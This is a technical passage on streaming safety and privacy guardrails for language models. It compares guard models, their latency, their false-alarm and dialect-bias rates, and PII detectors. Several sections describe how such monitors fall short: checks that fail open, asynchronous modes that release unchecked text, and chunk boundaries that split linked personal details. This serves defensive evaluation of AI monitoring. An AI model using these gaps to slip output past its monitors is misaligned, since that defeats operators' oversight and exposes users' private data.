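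Checks that are fast enough on average can still cause stalls. If one check in a hundred is slow enough to cause a stall, about 14 per cent of 15-sentence answers will contain at least one stall. An operator should therefore apply the no-stall condition to the slowest checks that users regularly encounter rather than to the average check.

Checks that run at the same time delay the output by as long as the slowest one takes, while the times of checks run one after another add up. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that the first layer of guardrails added about half a second on average and later layers added very little. Detection of policy violations rose from 75 to 83 per cent with the first layer and towards 99 per cent with the rest. If checking a chunk took half a second, a model generating 50 tokens per second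 would need chunks of at least 25 tokens to avoid a stall.

A guard that rereads the whole answer so far after each of 15 sentences processes 2,400 tokens to check a 300-token answer, unless it stores intermediate results. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* describes how this rereading affects cost. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests between applications and models, and it can send text to Amazon's guardrail service while an answer is streaming. In one mode, it makes a separate network call after every fifth piece of the stream and submits all the text so far, which Amazon charges for each time. If each piece is one token, a 300-token answer takes 60 calls and the service processes about 9,150 tokens, some thirty times the length of the answer.

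### SentGuard

Yu and colleagues built SentGuard to use the parallel schedule. Its buffer collects tokens until it reaches a punctuation mark, and the guard then judges the user's request together with the answer up to that point. While the guard checks this chunk, the model generates the next one into the hidden buffer, and the user sees only the chunks before it. If the guard finds a problem, the system can stop the answer or replace what follows before the user sees the chunk being checked.

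The "sentences" that SentGuard checks are often shorter than full sentences because it splits text at commas as well as full stops. The chunks in the timing test average about 10 tokens. The guard is a small language model with 4 billion parameters, and it outputs its verdict (safe, uncertain or unsafe) before its supporting evidence so that the system can act without waiting for the explanation.

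#### Training on unfinished answers

Training a guard only on complete answers gives it no examples of partial ones. Yu and colleagues therefore created StreamSafe, a collection of about 62,000 full and partial conversations. Some come from Aegis 2.0, a publicly available safety dataset. For the rest, the researchers generated potentially harmful requests and had language models produce safe and unsafe answers.

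For each unsafe answer, an annotation marks the first sentence that contains evidence of harm. Suppose a ten-sentence answer gives away someone's home address in the fourth sentence. The prefix ending at the third sentence and one shorter prefix count as safe. The prefixes ending at the fourth, fifth and sixth sentences count as unsafe, and so does the complete answer. The researchers took one early prefix and the full text from each safe answer. The guard is thus trained on text from both before and after the first evidence of harm.

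Training has two stages. In the first, the guard learns to judge complete conversations. In the second, it learns from complete conversations and prefixes together, by minimising

total loss = loss on complete answers + λ × loss on prefixes

The *loss* measures how far the guard's output is from the correct annotation, and λ, which Yu and colleagues set to 4, gives the prefixes extra weight. On WildGuardTest, an existing benchmark, a guard trained only on complete answers flagged 61.3 per cent of unsafe answers within two sentences. Adding prefixes in the second stage raised this to 88.7 per cent.

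The size of the guard mattered much less. On StreamSafe, versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters both flagged just under 90 per cent of unsafe answers within two sentences. If this holds for other rules, an operator can choose a small, fast guard without giving up much accuracy.

#### Results

The researchers compared SentGuard with other guards on StreamSafe and four existing benchmarks. They revealed each answer sentence by sentence and counted an "uncertain" verdict from SentGuard as a flag. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks.

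| Guard | Designed to judge | Unsafe answers flagged within two sentences | Safe answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | Sentence prefixes | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | Every token | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | Whole answers | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| WildGuard-7B | Whole answers | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Whole answers | 73.7% | 22.9% |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | Whole answers | 58.1% | 11.5% |

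SentGuard had an advantage on StreamSafe because its training data came from the same collection. With that benchmark excluded, it still flagged 90.7 per cent of unsafe answers within two sentences, against 77.8 per cent for the token-level guard, and both had false positive rates of about 8 per cent. The whole-answer guards were not built to judge unfinished answers. On complete answers, the best of them, Qwen3Guard, almost matched SentGuard, with an average F1 score (which combines missed violations and false alarms) of 88.5 per cent against 88.7.

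A streaming false positive rate counts a safe answer as wrongly flagged if any of its prefixes triggers an alarm, so more frequent checks create more chances for error. If each check wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of safe text and the errors were independent, 16 checks would flag 7.7 per cent of safe answers and 160 checks would flag 55 per cent. The real increase is smaller because successive prefixes are mostly the same text, so their errors tend to coincide. Still, a rate of 7.4 per cent means that about one safe answer in thirteen is wrongly flagged. Ordinary traffic may produce fewer false alarms than safety benchmarks, which contain many answers on sensitive subjects.

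Yu and colleagues simulated the delay by replaying answers averaging 160 tokens in 16 chunks, with each check fixed at 36 milliseconds. Blocking checks added 576 milliseconds. Parallel checks added only 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, the same as a single check at the end. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk took less time to generate than to check, and the added time rose to a little over 100 milliseconds. The simulation did not include network calls, queues or variation in check time, so checks on a busy service would fall behind generation at a lower speed.

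#### What the tests say about bias and privacy

The timing results apply to any rule, because the no-stall condition depends only on how long a check takes. The accuracy results are harder to apply to fairness and privacy rules. StreamSafe covers eight kinds of harm, including disclosure of personal information, but bias shares a category with insults, threats and misinformation. Yu and colleagues give no separate results for disclosure of personal information or for bias.

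The measure of early detection also suits some violations better than others, because it counts sentences from the start of the answer rather than from the start of the violation. Many unsafe answers in these benchmarks respond to a harmful request, which the guard can read, so an early flag is often correct. But a model given a harmless request for a letter to an employer might write eleven harmless sentences before disclosing a diagnosis in the twelfth. The share of answers flagged within two sentences is a poor measure of how quickly a guard would catch that disclosure.

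Splitting at punctuation also causes a privacy problem. The software has no special rule for full stops inside web addresses or commas inside numbers, so it would also split maria.keller@example.com after "maria." and could release the first name before the guard had checked the rest. A guard for personal information needs a rule that keeps such strings together. SentGuard cannot detect the salary gap between Daniel and Danielle at any chunk size, because it checks one conversation at a time.

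### How current products stream

Commercial guardrails generally let the operator choose whether to hold text until it passes or show it immediately. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models from several developers, holds text by default. In this synchronous mode, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the guardrail buffers one or more chunks and checks them before the user receives them. In asynchronous mode, the user receives each chunk immediately while the guardrail scans in the background and blocks later chunks once it finds a violation.

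Asynchronous mode can't mask sensitive information because the text leaves the service before the guardrail can replace anything in it. An operator who wants to hide a phone number but keep the rest of the answer therefore has to accept the delay of synchronous mode.

Microsoft's Azure offers a similar choice. By default it releases text in checked chunks, while its Asynchronous Filter shows each token immediately. In 2024, Microsoft's *Content filtering* listed the asynchronous option as a preview for approved customers, and *Content streaming* now lists it as available to everyone. Microsoft guarantees that this option will signal a violation within about 1,000 characters, or roughly 250 tokens of English text, which takes up to five seconds to generate at 50 tokens a second. Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the asynchronous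 option for uses such as internal development tools.

Advice to developers shows the pressure to choose speed. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page from a toolkit for building AI applications, addresses complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in large chunks. Based on users' reports, it suggests switching to the Asynchronous Filter, which makes the text flow smoothly because the user no longer waits for the check.

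OpenAI Guardrails, a toolkit for developers, has two settings and nothing in between. By default, it finishes all checks before showing any output, according to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*. With streaming on, it sends the answer to the user immediately and runs the output checks in parallel, so violating text may appear briefly before a check stops it.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails can hold each chunk until it has been checked, but by default it shows the chunk before checking it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives the default chunk size as 200 tokens. At the speeds in the worked example, users would wait about four seconds for the first text if an operator switched to holding chunks of that size. NVIDIA's sample configuration for maximum safety uses chunks of 300 tokens, so the example's entire answer would arrive at once. Much smaller chunks would restore the benefit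 of streaming if the check is fast enough.

NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to GPT-4o in which the mean time to first token was 0.55 seconds with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. But the test used the default setting, which sends text to users before checking it, so 0.55 seconds is how long users waited to see unchecked text.

When NeMo Guardrails checks a new chunk, it includes the last 50 tokens of the previous one, so that a sentence crossing the boundary remains whole. This doesn't help with facts that are further apart. If "Maria Keller" appears at token 100 and "her lithium" at token 320, the first check includes the name but not the drug, and the second, which covers tokens 151 to 400, includes the drug but not the name. A reader of the full answer would know whose treatment it is, but neither check includes enough text to show this.

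Cisco's DefenseClaw gateway holds the first 1,024 bytes of an answer by default, about 250 tokens of English, then scans again each time the text has grown by at least 500 characters. These scans look only for fixed patterns because, Cisco says, calling a language model as a judge for every chunk would be too slow. They can catch a credential with a recognisable format early, but a stereotype in ordinary words can't be caught before the full inspection, which happens when the answer is complete. At 50 tokens a second, 500 characters take about two and a half seconds to generate, so a small judge running in parallel could meet the no-stall condition. SentGuard's checks take only 36 milliseconds.

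An operator also has to decide what happens when a check runs out of time. In Azure, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* tells developers to look for an error message that shows this. LiteLLM instead fails the request if it can't reach Amazon's guardrail. For an assistant with access to medical records, a failed request is usually easier to fix than a disclosed diagnosis.

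## Judging an answer before it is finished

A fast check is useful only if it works on unfinished text. Suppose a pupil asks how the Nazis turned Germans against their neighbours, and the answer so far is "Propaganda taught children that Jews were". The finished answer will be ordinary history, but the check has to be made now, when the text looks like the start of a slander.

### Why whole-answer classifiers fail on prefixes

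A typical safety classifier is a language model with a new output layer. It processes the request and the answer, then converts the vector computed at the last token into a probability that the answer is harmful. If its training examples are all finished answers, it can learn to treat a slander with no comment after it as an endorsement. This rule is reasonable for finished answers but unreliable for partial ones, because the comment may still be coming.

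Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained classifiers on finished answers and then ran them on every successive prefix. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of benign answers when given the full text and 36.8 per cent when run on the prefixes, even though the test counted an answer as flagged only after ten tokens had each scored at least 0.9. Smaller versions of the same model wrongly flagged fewer answers on prefixes, 12 per cent with half a billion parameters and 21 per cent with 1.5 billion, so a bigger classifier does not solve the problem.

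A guard can learn to judge unfinished answers by training on prefixes, but each prefix needs a label that reflects what it contains or how it is likely to continue. Kavumba and colleagues point out that if each prefix gets the label of the finished answer, "The" counts as harmful whenever it opens a harmful answer. Researchers have tried several ways of producing labels that reflect the prefix itself or its likely continuation.

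### Learning from tokens and whole answers together

Li, Sheng and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 prompt-answer pairs, to train a guard called the Streaming Content Monitor. To label individual tokens, they first had a language model split each answer into sentences and mark the harmful ones. They kept only answers whose sentence labels agreed with the label of the whole answer. Software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful and left words such as "of" and "the" as benign.

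The monitor has two outputs during training. One scores each token, and the other scores the whole answer from its last token. Training minimises

L = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_answer + β × L_logic

The first two terms measure the errors of the two outputs, and α and β set the weights. The third term penalises contradictions between them:

L_logic = −log(1 − a + a × m)

Here a is the predicted probability that the answer is harmful and m is the highest score of any of its tokens. If a is 0.9, the penalty is 1.27 when m is 0.2 and falls to 0.05 when m is 0.95. The term therefore pushes the monitor to give a high score to at least one token in any answer it rates as harmful, so the rating of the whole answer influences the scores of single tokens.

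In use, the monitor drops the whole-answer output and stops an answer once k of its tokens have scored above a threshold. With k set to 4, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 97.2 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of benign ones. On average, it needed only the first 18 per cent of an answer's tokens. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased precision, the share of alarms that are correct, from about 84 to 98 per cent, but lowered the share of harmful answers caught from about 99 to 91 per cent.

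For present purposes, the 18 per cent figure overstates how well the method works, much as SentGuard's early-detection figures do, because the monitor can read the prompt as well as the answer. All but 160 of the 12,837 harmful answers in FineHarm respond to a harmful prompt.

### Finding the first unsafe token

Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, looks for the point at which an answer becomes unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan et al., 2025) describes how the team located that point in its training data without having people label every token.

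For each prefix of an unsafe answer, several language models write continuations, and a whole-answer guard judges the completed answers. If at least 85 per cent of them are unsafe or "controversial", the last token of the prefix becomes a candidate boundary. Language models sometimes continue a harmless beginning in a harmful way, so a second, larger model judges the prefix alone and is told not to guess what follows. The boundary is the first token at which the prefix fails both tests. That token and everything after it get the answer's label, and everything before it is labelled safe.

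The guard is a separate language model that processes the stream one token at a time and reuses its earlier computation. At each token, one output gives the severity (safe, controversial or unsafe) and another gives the category of harm. An operator can run it in strict mode, which treats controversial text as unsafe, or in loose mode, which lets it through.

To test the timing, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 unsafe answers. In about 86 per cent of them, the guard first raised an alarm in that sentence. Reasoning traces were harder to judge. Of 569 examples that included them, the guard flagged 66.8 per cent within the first 128 tokens. On finished English answers, the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard averages an F1 score of 81.1, against 83.9 for the whole-answer version. The gap of almost three points is a rough measure of the performance lost by judging without the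 rest of the text.

### Forecasting the harm to come

Kavumba and colleagues' guard, StreamGuard, estimates where a prefix is likely to lead. Take the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a boundary detector may still pass it, but most continuations would be harmful. StreamGuard gives each prefix a *value*, the expected harm of the finished answer:

V(x, y_1 ... y_t) = E[ O(x, y_1 ... y_t, c) ]

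Here x is the prompt, c is a continuation drawn at random from those that language models are likely to write, and O is a judge that scores the completed answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Nobody can average over every possible continuation, so the researchers estimate the value from M samples:

v_t = (1/M) × Σ O(x, y_1 ... y_t, c_m)

For each prefix, the researchers sample 16 completed answers, four from each of four models in the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and Qwen3Guard scores them. If 12 score 1 and the others 0, the prefix gets a target of 0.75. The target for the complete answer is its known label. The researchers do this sampling only when preparing the training data. In use, StreamGuard predicts the value directly from the prefix and raises an alarm if it is above 0.5.

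The researchers tested the guard on the same 813 unsafe answers. A guard that flagged everything would score perfectly on these, so they measured false alarms separately, on safe answers from the XSTest benchmark that are worded like unsafe ones. The last two rows of the table show versions trained on the highest or lowest of the 16 scores instead of their average.

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | Caught on time | Caught late | Missed | Safe answers flagged |
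|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 answers, a modest improvement on Qwen3Guard-Stream, which missed about 64 with practically the same rate of false alarms. An alarm counted as "on time" if it came no later than the last token of the first unsafe sentence. That is too late for a phone number in the middle of the sentence unless the product is holding the text back. In 91 per cent of the examples, the unsafe sentence was the first sentence of the answer, so the test gives little evidence about later violations.

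#### Measured latency

An appendix reports how long each decision takes on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip. The researchers began with 1,024 tokens of text, timed the next 1,024, and averaged over 100 runs. The versions of StreamGuard took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per token. The models they were guarding took 9.8 milliseconds per token (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) and 99.2 milliseconds (the version with 70 billion). If r is the time per decision and g the inter-token latency, the number of extra tokens that reach the user before a verdict is about

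max(0, ⌈r/g⌉ − 1)

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For the slowest pairing, r/g is 0.97, so on average the verdict on one token arrives just before the next token. A margin of 3 per cent would not survive a network call or a short queue. Beside the 70-billion-parameter model, the same guard uses less than a tenth of the available time.

#### Forecasts for harmless requests

Forecasting works better for bomb instructions than for stereotypes. Suppose a manager asks why a colleague missed a deadline, and the answer begins "She was late because". If one continuation in 16 blames her nationality, the target value is correctly about 0.06, far below the threshold. The forecast can rise only once the stereotype is likely, which may be only a word or two before it appears.

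A second difficulty is that the researchers sampled training continuations only for unsafe prompts, because all the unsafe answers in their datasets came from such prompts. StreamGuard has therefore had little chance to learn how a harmless request can lead to an unsafe answer. Leaks of memorised data are even harder to predict, because after "You can reach her at", the sampling models would supply invented phone numbers, while the guarded model might supply the real one.

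### Reading the model's own activations

A separate guard has to interpret the text, repeating work that the model generating it has already done. Some monitors avoid this repetition by using that model's activations, the vectors it already computes for each token.

Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced ShieldHead, which attaches a small classifier to the model and trains it on labels for both tokens and sentences. According to the *ShieldHead* abstract, it needs less than a millisecond per decision and has about 99 per cent fewer parameters than LlamaGuard, a widely used guard that judges whole answers.

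Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, add a memory, so that evidence can build up over an answer. At each token, the monitor combines the new activation with what it remembers to form a candidate memory, and then mixes old and new:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate

The monitor computes z, which lies between 0 and 1, from the text itself. A neutral word can leave the memory almost unchanged, while a telling one can overwrite most of it. (In the full system, z is a vector, so different parts of the memory can change at different speeds.)

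Kelp needs only one label per answer for training. The training treats the first ten tokens as benign, requires the last ten to match the answer's label, and penalises risk scores that fluctuate or fall after rising. For streaming, this training matters more than the memory. With the memory alone, Kelp's F1 score on one benchmark (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.84 when only the last token decided the verdict, but 0.51 when any single token could stop the answer. With the training added, the scores were 0.85 and 0.83. A version of ShieldHead that the researchers trained themselves dropped from 0.59 to 0.33 when the rule changed in the same way.

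Kelp has 20 million parameters, far fewer than an 8-billion-parameter guard. It raised the time to generate 1,024 tokens from 22.68 to 23.10 seconds, an increase of about 0.4 milliseconds per token.

*AERIC* (2026) describes a still smaller monitor, with just 387 trainable parameters. It combines three scores at each token:

score = f − α × c + β × r

Here f estimates whether harm is about to begin, c estimates whether the text is supportive or calming, and r measures how far the activations have moved in a direction typical of unsafe answers to the same prompt. The monitor includes c because a careful reply to someone in distress shares much of its vocabulary with a dangerous one. The monitor added 2.3 per cent to generation time, while the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream added 79 per cent. A guard running in parallel on its own chip would delay the answer less, but the operator would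 have to pay for the chip.

*AERIC* also tests the monitor on conversations in which harm depends on context. Of these tests, this one is the most similar to detecting a politely worded stereotype. When one unsafe and one safe reply were drawn at random from the DiaSafety benchmark, the monitor gave the unsafe one the higher risk score 71 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 50 per cent for guessing. The difference between the two monitors is within the margin of error, and neither is accurate enough to stop answers on its own.

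These savings are available only to operators who can read the model's activations, such as those who run an open model or companies that serve their own closed one. A business that uses a model through an ordinary API receives only text, so it has to use a text-based guard. An activation monitor is also specific to one model. Li, Wu and colleagues found that training on answers from a closely related model worked nearly as well as training on the guarded model's own answers, but answers from another model family worked noticeably worse. StreamGuard avoids most of this problem because its training targets are attached to pieces of text. A small Gemma model trained on targets originally prepared for Llama caught 92.3 per cent of the 813 answers on time.

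### How false alarms add up

Suppose a check wrongly flags acceptable text with probability p, and a guardrail runs it m times during an answer. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If the chance of a false alarm on each check, p, is 0.1 per cent, checking 15 sentences gives a false alarm in about 1.5 per cent of acceptable answers, and checking each of 300 tokens gives one in about 26 per cent. A detector that looks excellent in a test of single checks would therefore raise too many false alarms in a product that checks every token.

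As with SentGuard, though, real errors tend to coincide because neighbouring prefixes share most of their text. However dependent the errors are, the rate for the whole answer must lie between p and m × p, here 0.1 and 30 per cent. Li, Wu and colleagues' results on FineHarm suggest how much dependence lowers the rate. Kelp wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of benign answers when only the last token counted, and 3.6 per cent when any token could raise the alarm. If errors had occurred independently at a rate of 2 per cent per token, 98 per cent of benign 200-token answers would have been flagged.

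When errors at different tokens are dependent, they concentrate in fewer answers, which lowers the overall rate of wrongly stopped answers. An answer about pasta is at almost no risk at any token, while one about the history of lynching is at risk throughout. The overall rate can therefore look acceptable even when people who ask about certain subjects repeatedly have their answers stopped.

Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm only if two tokens in a row look unsafe, and Kavumba and colleagues use the same rule for StreamGuard. If errors are independent, this would cut the share of 300-token answers wrongly flagged from 26 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. The rule helps much less if errors are clustered, because it doesn't remove false alarms that last more than one token. If half of all false alarms continue to the next token, a single-token rule wrongly flags about 14 per cent of 300-token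 answers and the two-token rule about 7 per cent. The two-token rule also delays every correct alarm by a token, and it can't catch a violation that appears only at the last token.

*AERIC* uses a running average for the same purpose:

average now = 0.3 × score now + 0.7 × previous average

A jump of 1 in the score raises the average by 0.3 after one token and by 0.66 if it lasts for three. The Streaming Content Monitor's counter, by contrast, never resets. If 1 per cent of benign tokens are flagged as harmful, independently of each other, stopping at the fourth flag cuts off about 35 per cent of benign 300-token answers and 99 per cent of benign 1,000-token ones. Operators using such a counter on long documents should raise the limit with length or count only recent tokens.

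When violations are rare, most alarms are false even if a guard wrongly flags only a small share of acceptable answers. If one answer in a thousand contains a violation, and a guard catches 95 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of acceptable answers, only about one alarm in 48 would be correct. The 4.5 per cent comes from XSTest's deliberately tricky answers, so an operator needs to measure the rate on real requests before letting a guard delete text.

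### What the labels contain

Most of these systems learn a single idea of harm, with privacy and bias somewhere inside it.

| System | Label for personal information | Label for bias | Results by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | None, only harmful or benign | None | None |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | A category of its own | Part of "Unethical Acts" | Only which category it gives to unsafe examples |
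| StreamGuard | None, one risk score | None | None |
| Kelp | None, only harmful or benign | None | None |

Qwen3Guard's privacy category covers the "unauthorized" disclosure of names, addresses, medical records and similar details. The text alone often doesn't show whether a disclosure is authorised, as in Maria Keller's case. The category for bias also covers insults, threats, defamation and extremism. A guard could score well on that category by recognising abuse and still let through a polite remark that people from some country are rarely punctual.

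Zhao and colleagues publish charts of how the 4-billion-parameter streaming guard sorts unsafe examples into categories. An operator would need other figures, such as how many wrongful disclosures the guard misses and how many legitimate letters containing a diagnosis it blocks. Without these, a high overall score is weak evidence that a guard can enforce a privacy rule, and even weaker evidence that it can enforce a rule against bias.

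### Uneven errors across dialects and groups

A guard can itself treat people unequally by wrongly flagging acceptable answers more often when they concern one group or use its dialect. Repeated checks can widen a small gap in error rates. If a guard wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of tokens in standard English and 0.2 per cent in another dialect, and one flag stops an answer, it would stop 26 per cent of acceptable 300-token answers in standard English and 45 per cent in the other dialect, assuming the errors are independent.

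The problem is older than language model guards. In 2018, Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google showed that classifiers of toxic comments gave high scores to harmless sentences with words such as "gay", because those words appeared so often in abusive training examples. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used collections of tweets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. Part of the cause was the people who labelled the data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in.

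Current streaming guards could easily have the same fault. Zhao and colleagues warn that Qwen3Guard may disproportionately flag content from some demographic, linguistic or cultural groups because of biases in its training data, but they don't measure the effect. Their results do show uneven performance across languages, at least for small guards. On one multilingual benchmark of answers, the smallest streaming guard has an F1 score of 76.1 in English and 67.8 in Japanese, while the largest scores 76.6 and 73.0. But F1 combines missed violations with false alarms, and differences between languages reveal little about dialects within one. *SalamahBench* (2026) evaluates the safety of Arabic language models by dialect and by category, but the published tests of these streaming guards don't include such a breakdown.

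The labelling methods described above can introduce such errors in several ways. FineHarm marks every noun in a harmful sentence as harmful, so in a sentence inciting hatred of Muslims, "Muslims" gets the same label as the insult. Benign answers that mention Muslims can correct this if the dataset contains enough of them. StreamGuard learns from Qwen3Guard's verdicts and can reproduce its systematic errors. Small guards may also rely more on surface wording. On XSTest's safe answers, the smallest StreamGuard, with 0.3 billion parameters, had a false positive rate of 11.6 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for the largest. Choosing a smaller guard for speed may therefore reduce accuracy most on innocent text that resembles abuse.

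Dixon and colleagues added harmless examples containing the affected words until those words no longer predicted abuse. Zhao and colleagues similarly pair dangerous requests with harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake", so that the guard does not react to "make". A slander about a religion would be paired with an ordinary sentence about its holidays. For dialects, Sap and colleagues' result suggests using annotators who know the dialect, or at least telling annotators which dialect they are reading.

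Kavumba and colleagues measured slightly more false alarms on XSTest in Qwen3Guard's loose mode than in its strict mode, 5.4 against 4.6 per cent for the largest version. This is hard to reconcile with the definitions, because loose mode flags only text the guard classes as plainly unsafe and so should raise fewer false alarms on borderline text. An operator should test the setting before relying on it. One way is to take acceptable answers, change only the group they mention or the dialect they use, and compare how often the guard stops each version.

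If a gap remains, the operator could set a separate alarm threshold for each dialect. The guardrail would then have to identify each user's dialect, which can amount to guessing the person's ethnicity.

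## Finding personal information in streamed text

A guardrail that only scores an answer for harm can block the answer but can't remove just part of it. To hide a phone number in a letter and keep the rest, a guardrail has to know which characters make up the number. Detectors of personal information mark these stretches of text, called *spans*, and label each one as a name, an address and so on. The fastest detectors take a fraction of a millisecond but find only text with a fixed format. The slowest can take half a second or more and can recognise a person from a description.

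### Patterns and checksums

A US social security number has three digits, then two, then four. A *regular expression* describes a format like this, and software can quickly search a text for matches. Some identifiers also contain a *checksum*, a digit that depends on all the others. Payment cards use the Luhn rule, which doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. A number passes if the total is divisible by 10. In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. Only one random number in ten passes, so the rule removes most false alarms from order numbers that happen to have 16 digits.

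Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Redacting Personal Data*, timed several detectors on 100 invented résumés of about 520 characters each. Searching with a set of patterns took 0.20 milliseconds per résumé, fast enough to run after every token. The patterns found 88.9 per cent of the 900 personal details. The 100 they missed were the names of the applicants' referees, because a name such as "Greta Fontaine" has no distinctive format to match. The applicants' own names were found only because the software already had them and searched for them.

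Patterns also miss identifiers written in unexpected forms. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tested Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, which combines patterns with a model that recognises names. Presidio found 2 per cent of partial mentions and 7 per cent of disguised ones.

### Recognising names

*Named-entity recognition* uses a model trained on texts in which the names of people, places and organisations are marked. In "I spoke to Greta Fontaine", the words "spoke to" suggest that a person follows. Yashwant and colleagues tried three designs that add such a model to the patterns. Presidio took 37.6 milliseconds per résumé. Using Presidio only for names cut this to 30.2 milliseconds, and directly calling spaCy, the name recogniser Presidio uses, cut it to 13.5. If a language model produces a token every 20 milliseconds, the fastest design could just keep up with checking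 one short answer at every token.

All three designs found all 900 details, but the test was easy because the résumés shared one layout and drew on only five referees' names. In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026), which used real legal case files, Presidio missed at least one name in 71.3 per cent of cases. Name recognisers also flag words that aren't names. Yashwant and colleagues had to add a list of exceptions because spaCy mistook the "jack" in "pallet jack" for a person's name.

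GLiNER is a family of small models that take the types of information to look for as ordinary words, such as "passport number", so an operator can add a type without retraining. One of these models, *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), tends to label common nouns, organisations and products as people. For live text, comparisons between detectors are therefore most useful at a low false positive rate. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) sets each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent on real chatbot conversations. At that setting, NVIDIA's version of GLiNER found 64 per cent of tax identification numbers in one benchmark and 93 per cent in another.

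### OpenAI Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that labels every token of a text in a single pass and can run on a laptop. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the developers started with a small language model, replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that assigns labels, and changed the model to use the text after each token as well as before it. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, but only 50 million are active for any one token, because each of its eight layers sends the token through only 4 of 128 small subnetworks.

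The filter looks for eight categories: account numbers, secrets such as passwords, and private names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses and dates. A token can begin a span, continue it, end it or form a whole span by itself, which makes four labels per category. One further label marks ordinary text:

8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels

Picking the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce nonsense, such as the end of a name that never began. The filter instead uses the *Viterbi algorithm*, which finds the best sequence of labels among those that make sense:

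total score = sum of the label scores + sum of the transition scores

Suppose that "Maria" scores 2.2 as a complete name and 2.0 as the beginning of one, while "Keller" scores 1.0 as a complete name and 3.0 as the end of one. If the filter labeled each word separately, it would choose "complete" and then "end", which is an impossible pair. If all allowed transitions score zero, "beginning, end" totals 5.0 and "complete, complete" totals 3.2, so the filter marks "Maria Keller" as one name. (The full version also scores how the sequence starts and ends.) An operator can change the transition scores to make the filter start spans more readily, which catches more personal information but also masks more harmless text.

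#### Benchmark results

On PII-Masking-300k, a collection of synthetic texts in several languages, the filter found 98.0 per cent of the personal tokens, and 94.0 per cent of the tokens it flagged were personal. Its F1 score was 96.0 per cent. OpenAI then excluded about 10,000 flagged spans that the dataset's labels had apparently omitted, which raised the score to 97.4 per cent. OpenAI did not use review to correct for the filter's apparent misses, because the model reviewing them agreed with people only 85 per cent of the time.

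The filter did worse on other material. In computer code, it found 96.5 per cent of the tokens in passwords and keys, but a quarter of the tokens it flagged were harmless. On SPY, a set of synthetic medical and legal questions, its F1 score was 54.5 per cent. Fine-tuning on a tenth of SPY's training data raised this to 96.2 per cent, partly because the filter learned SPY's unusual convention of labelling only the details of the person asking.

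*OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) tests the model of that name on 32 benchmarks without fine-tuning, and counts a span as correct only if its boundaries match exactly. The model beat Presidio on every personal-information benchmark used to compare them. Its average F1 scores were 78 per cent for email addresses and 76 per cent for phone numbers, but only 49 per cent for postal addresses and 40 per cent for names. On legal case files, it missed at least one name in 66.6 per cent of cases, only slightly better than Presidio.

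Uppala also found that the filter barely recognised names in Ukrainian and Persian, with F1 scores of 3 and 4 per cent. OpenAI's tests on synthetic text gave about 89 per cent for Russian and 88 for Arabic. The difference in texts may explain part of this gap, because the filter is supposed to ignore public figures, who appear often in the encyclopaedic text that Uppala used. But it cannot fully explain the low Ukrainian and Persian scores, since English scored 40 per cent on the same collection.

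In the model card's example, the filter took 65 milliseconds to process one short sentence. If it takes about as long for a 20-token sentence in a live service, it will finish well within the 400 milliseconds that the language model takes to write the next one.

### A language model as judge

A general language model can judge a text against a rule written in plain English. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77 per cent of the most sensitive items in REDACT, GPT-4.1 found 74 per cent and Presidio found 7 per cent. In the legal case files, a tool based on GPT-5.4 missed at least one name in 22.8 per cent of cases, about a third of Privacy Filter's rate.

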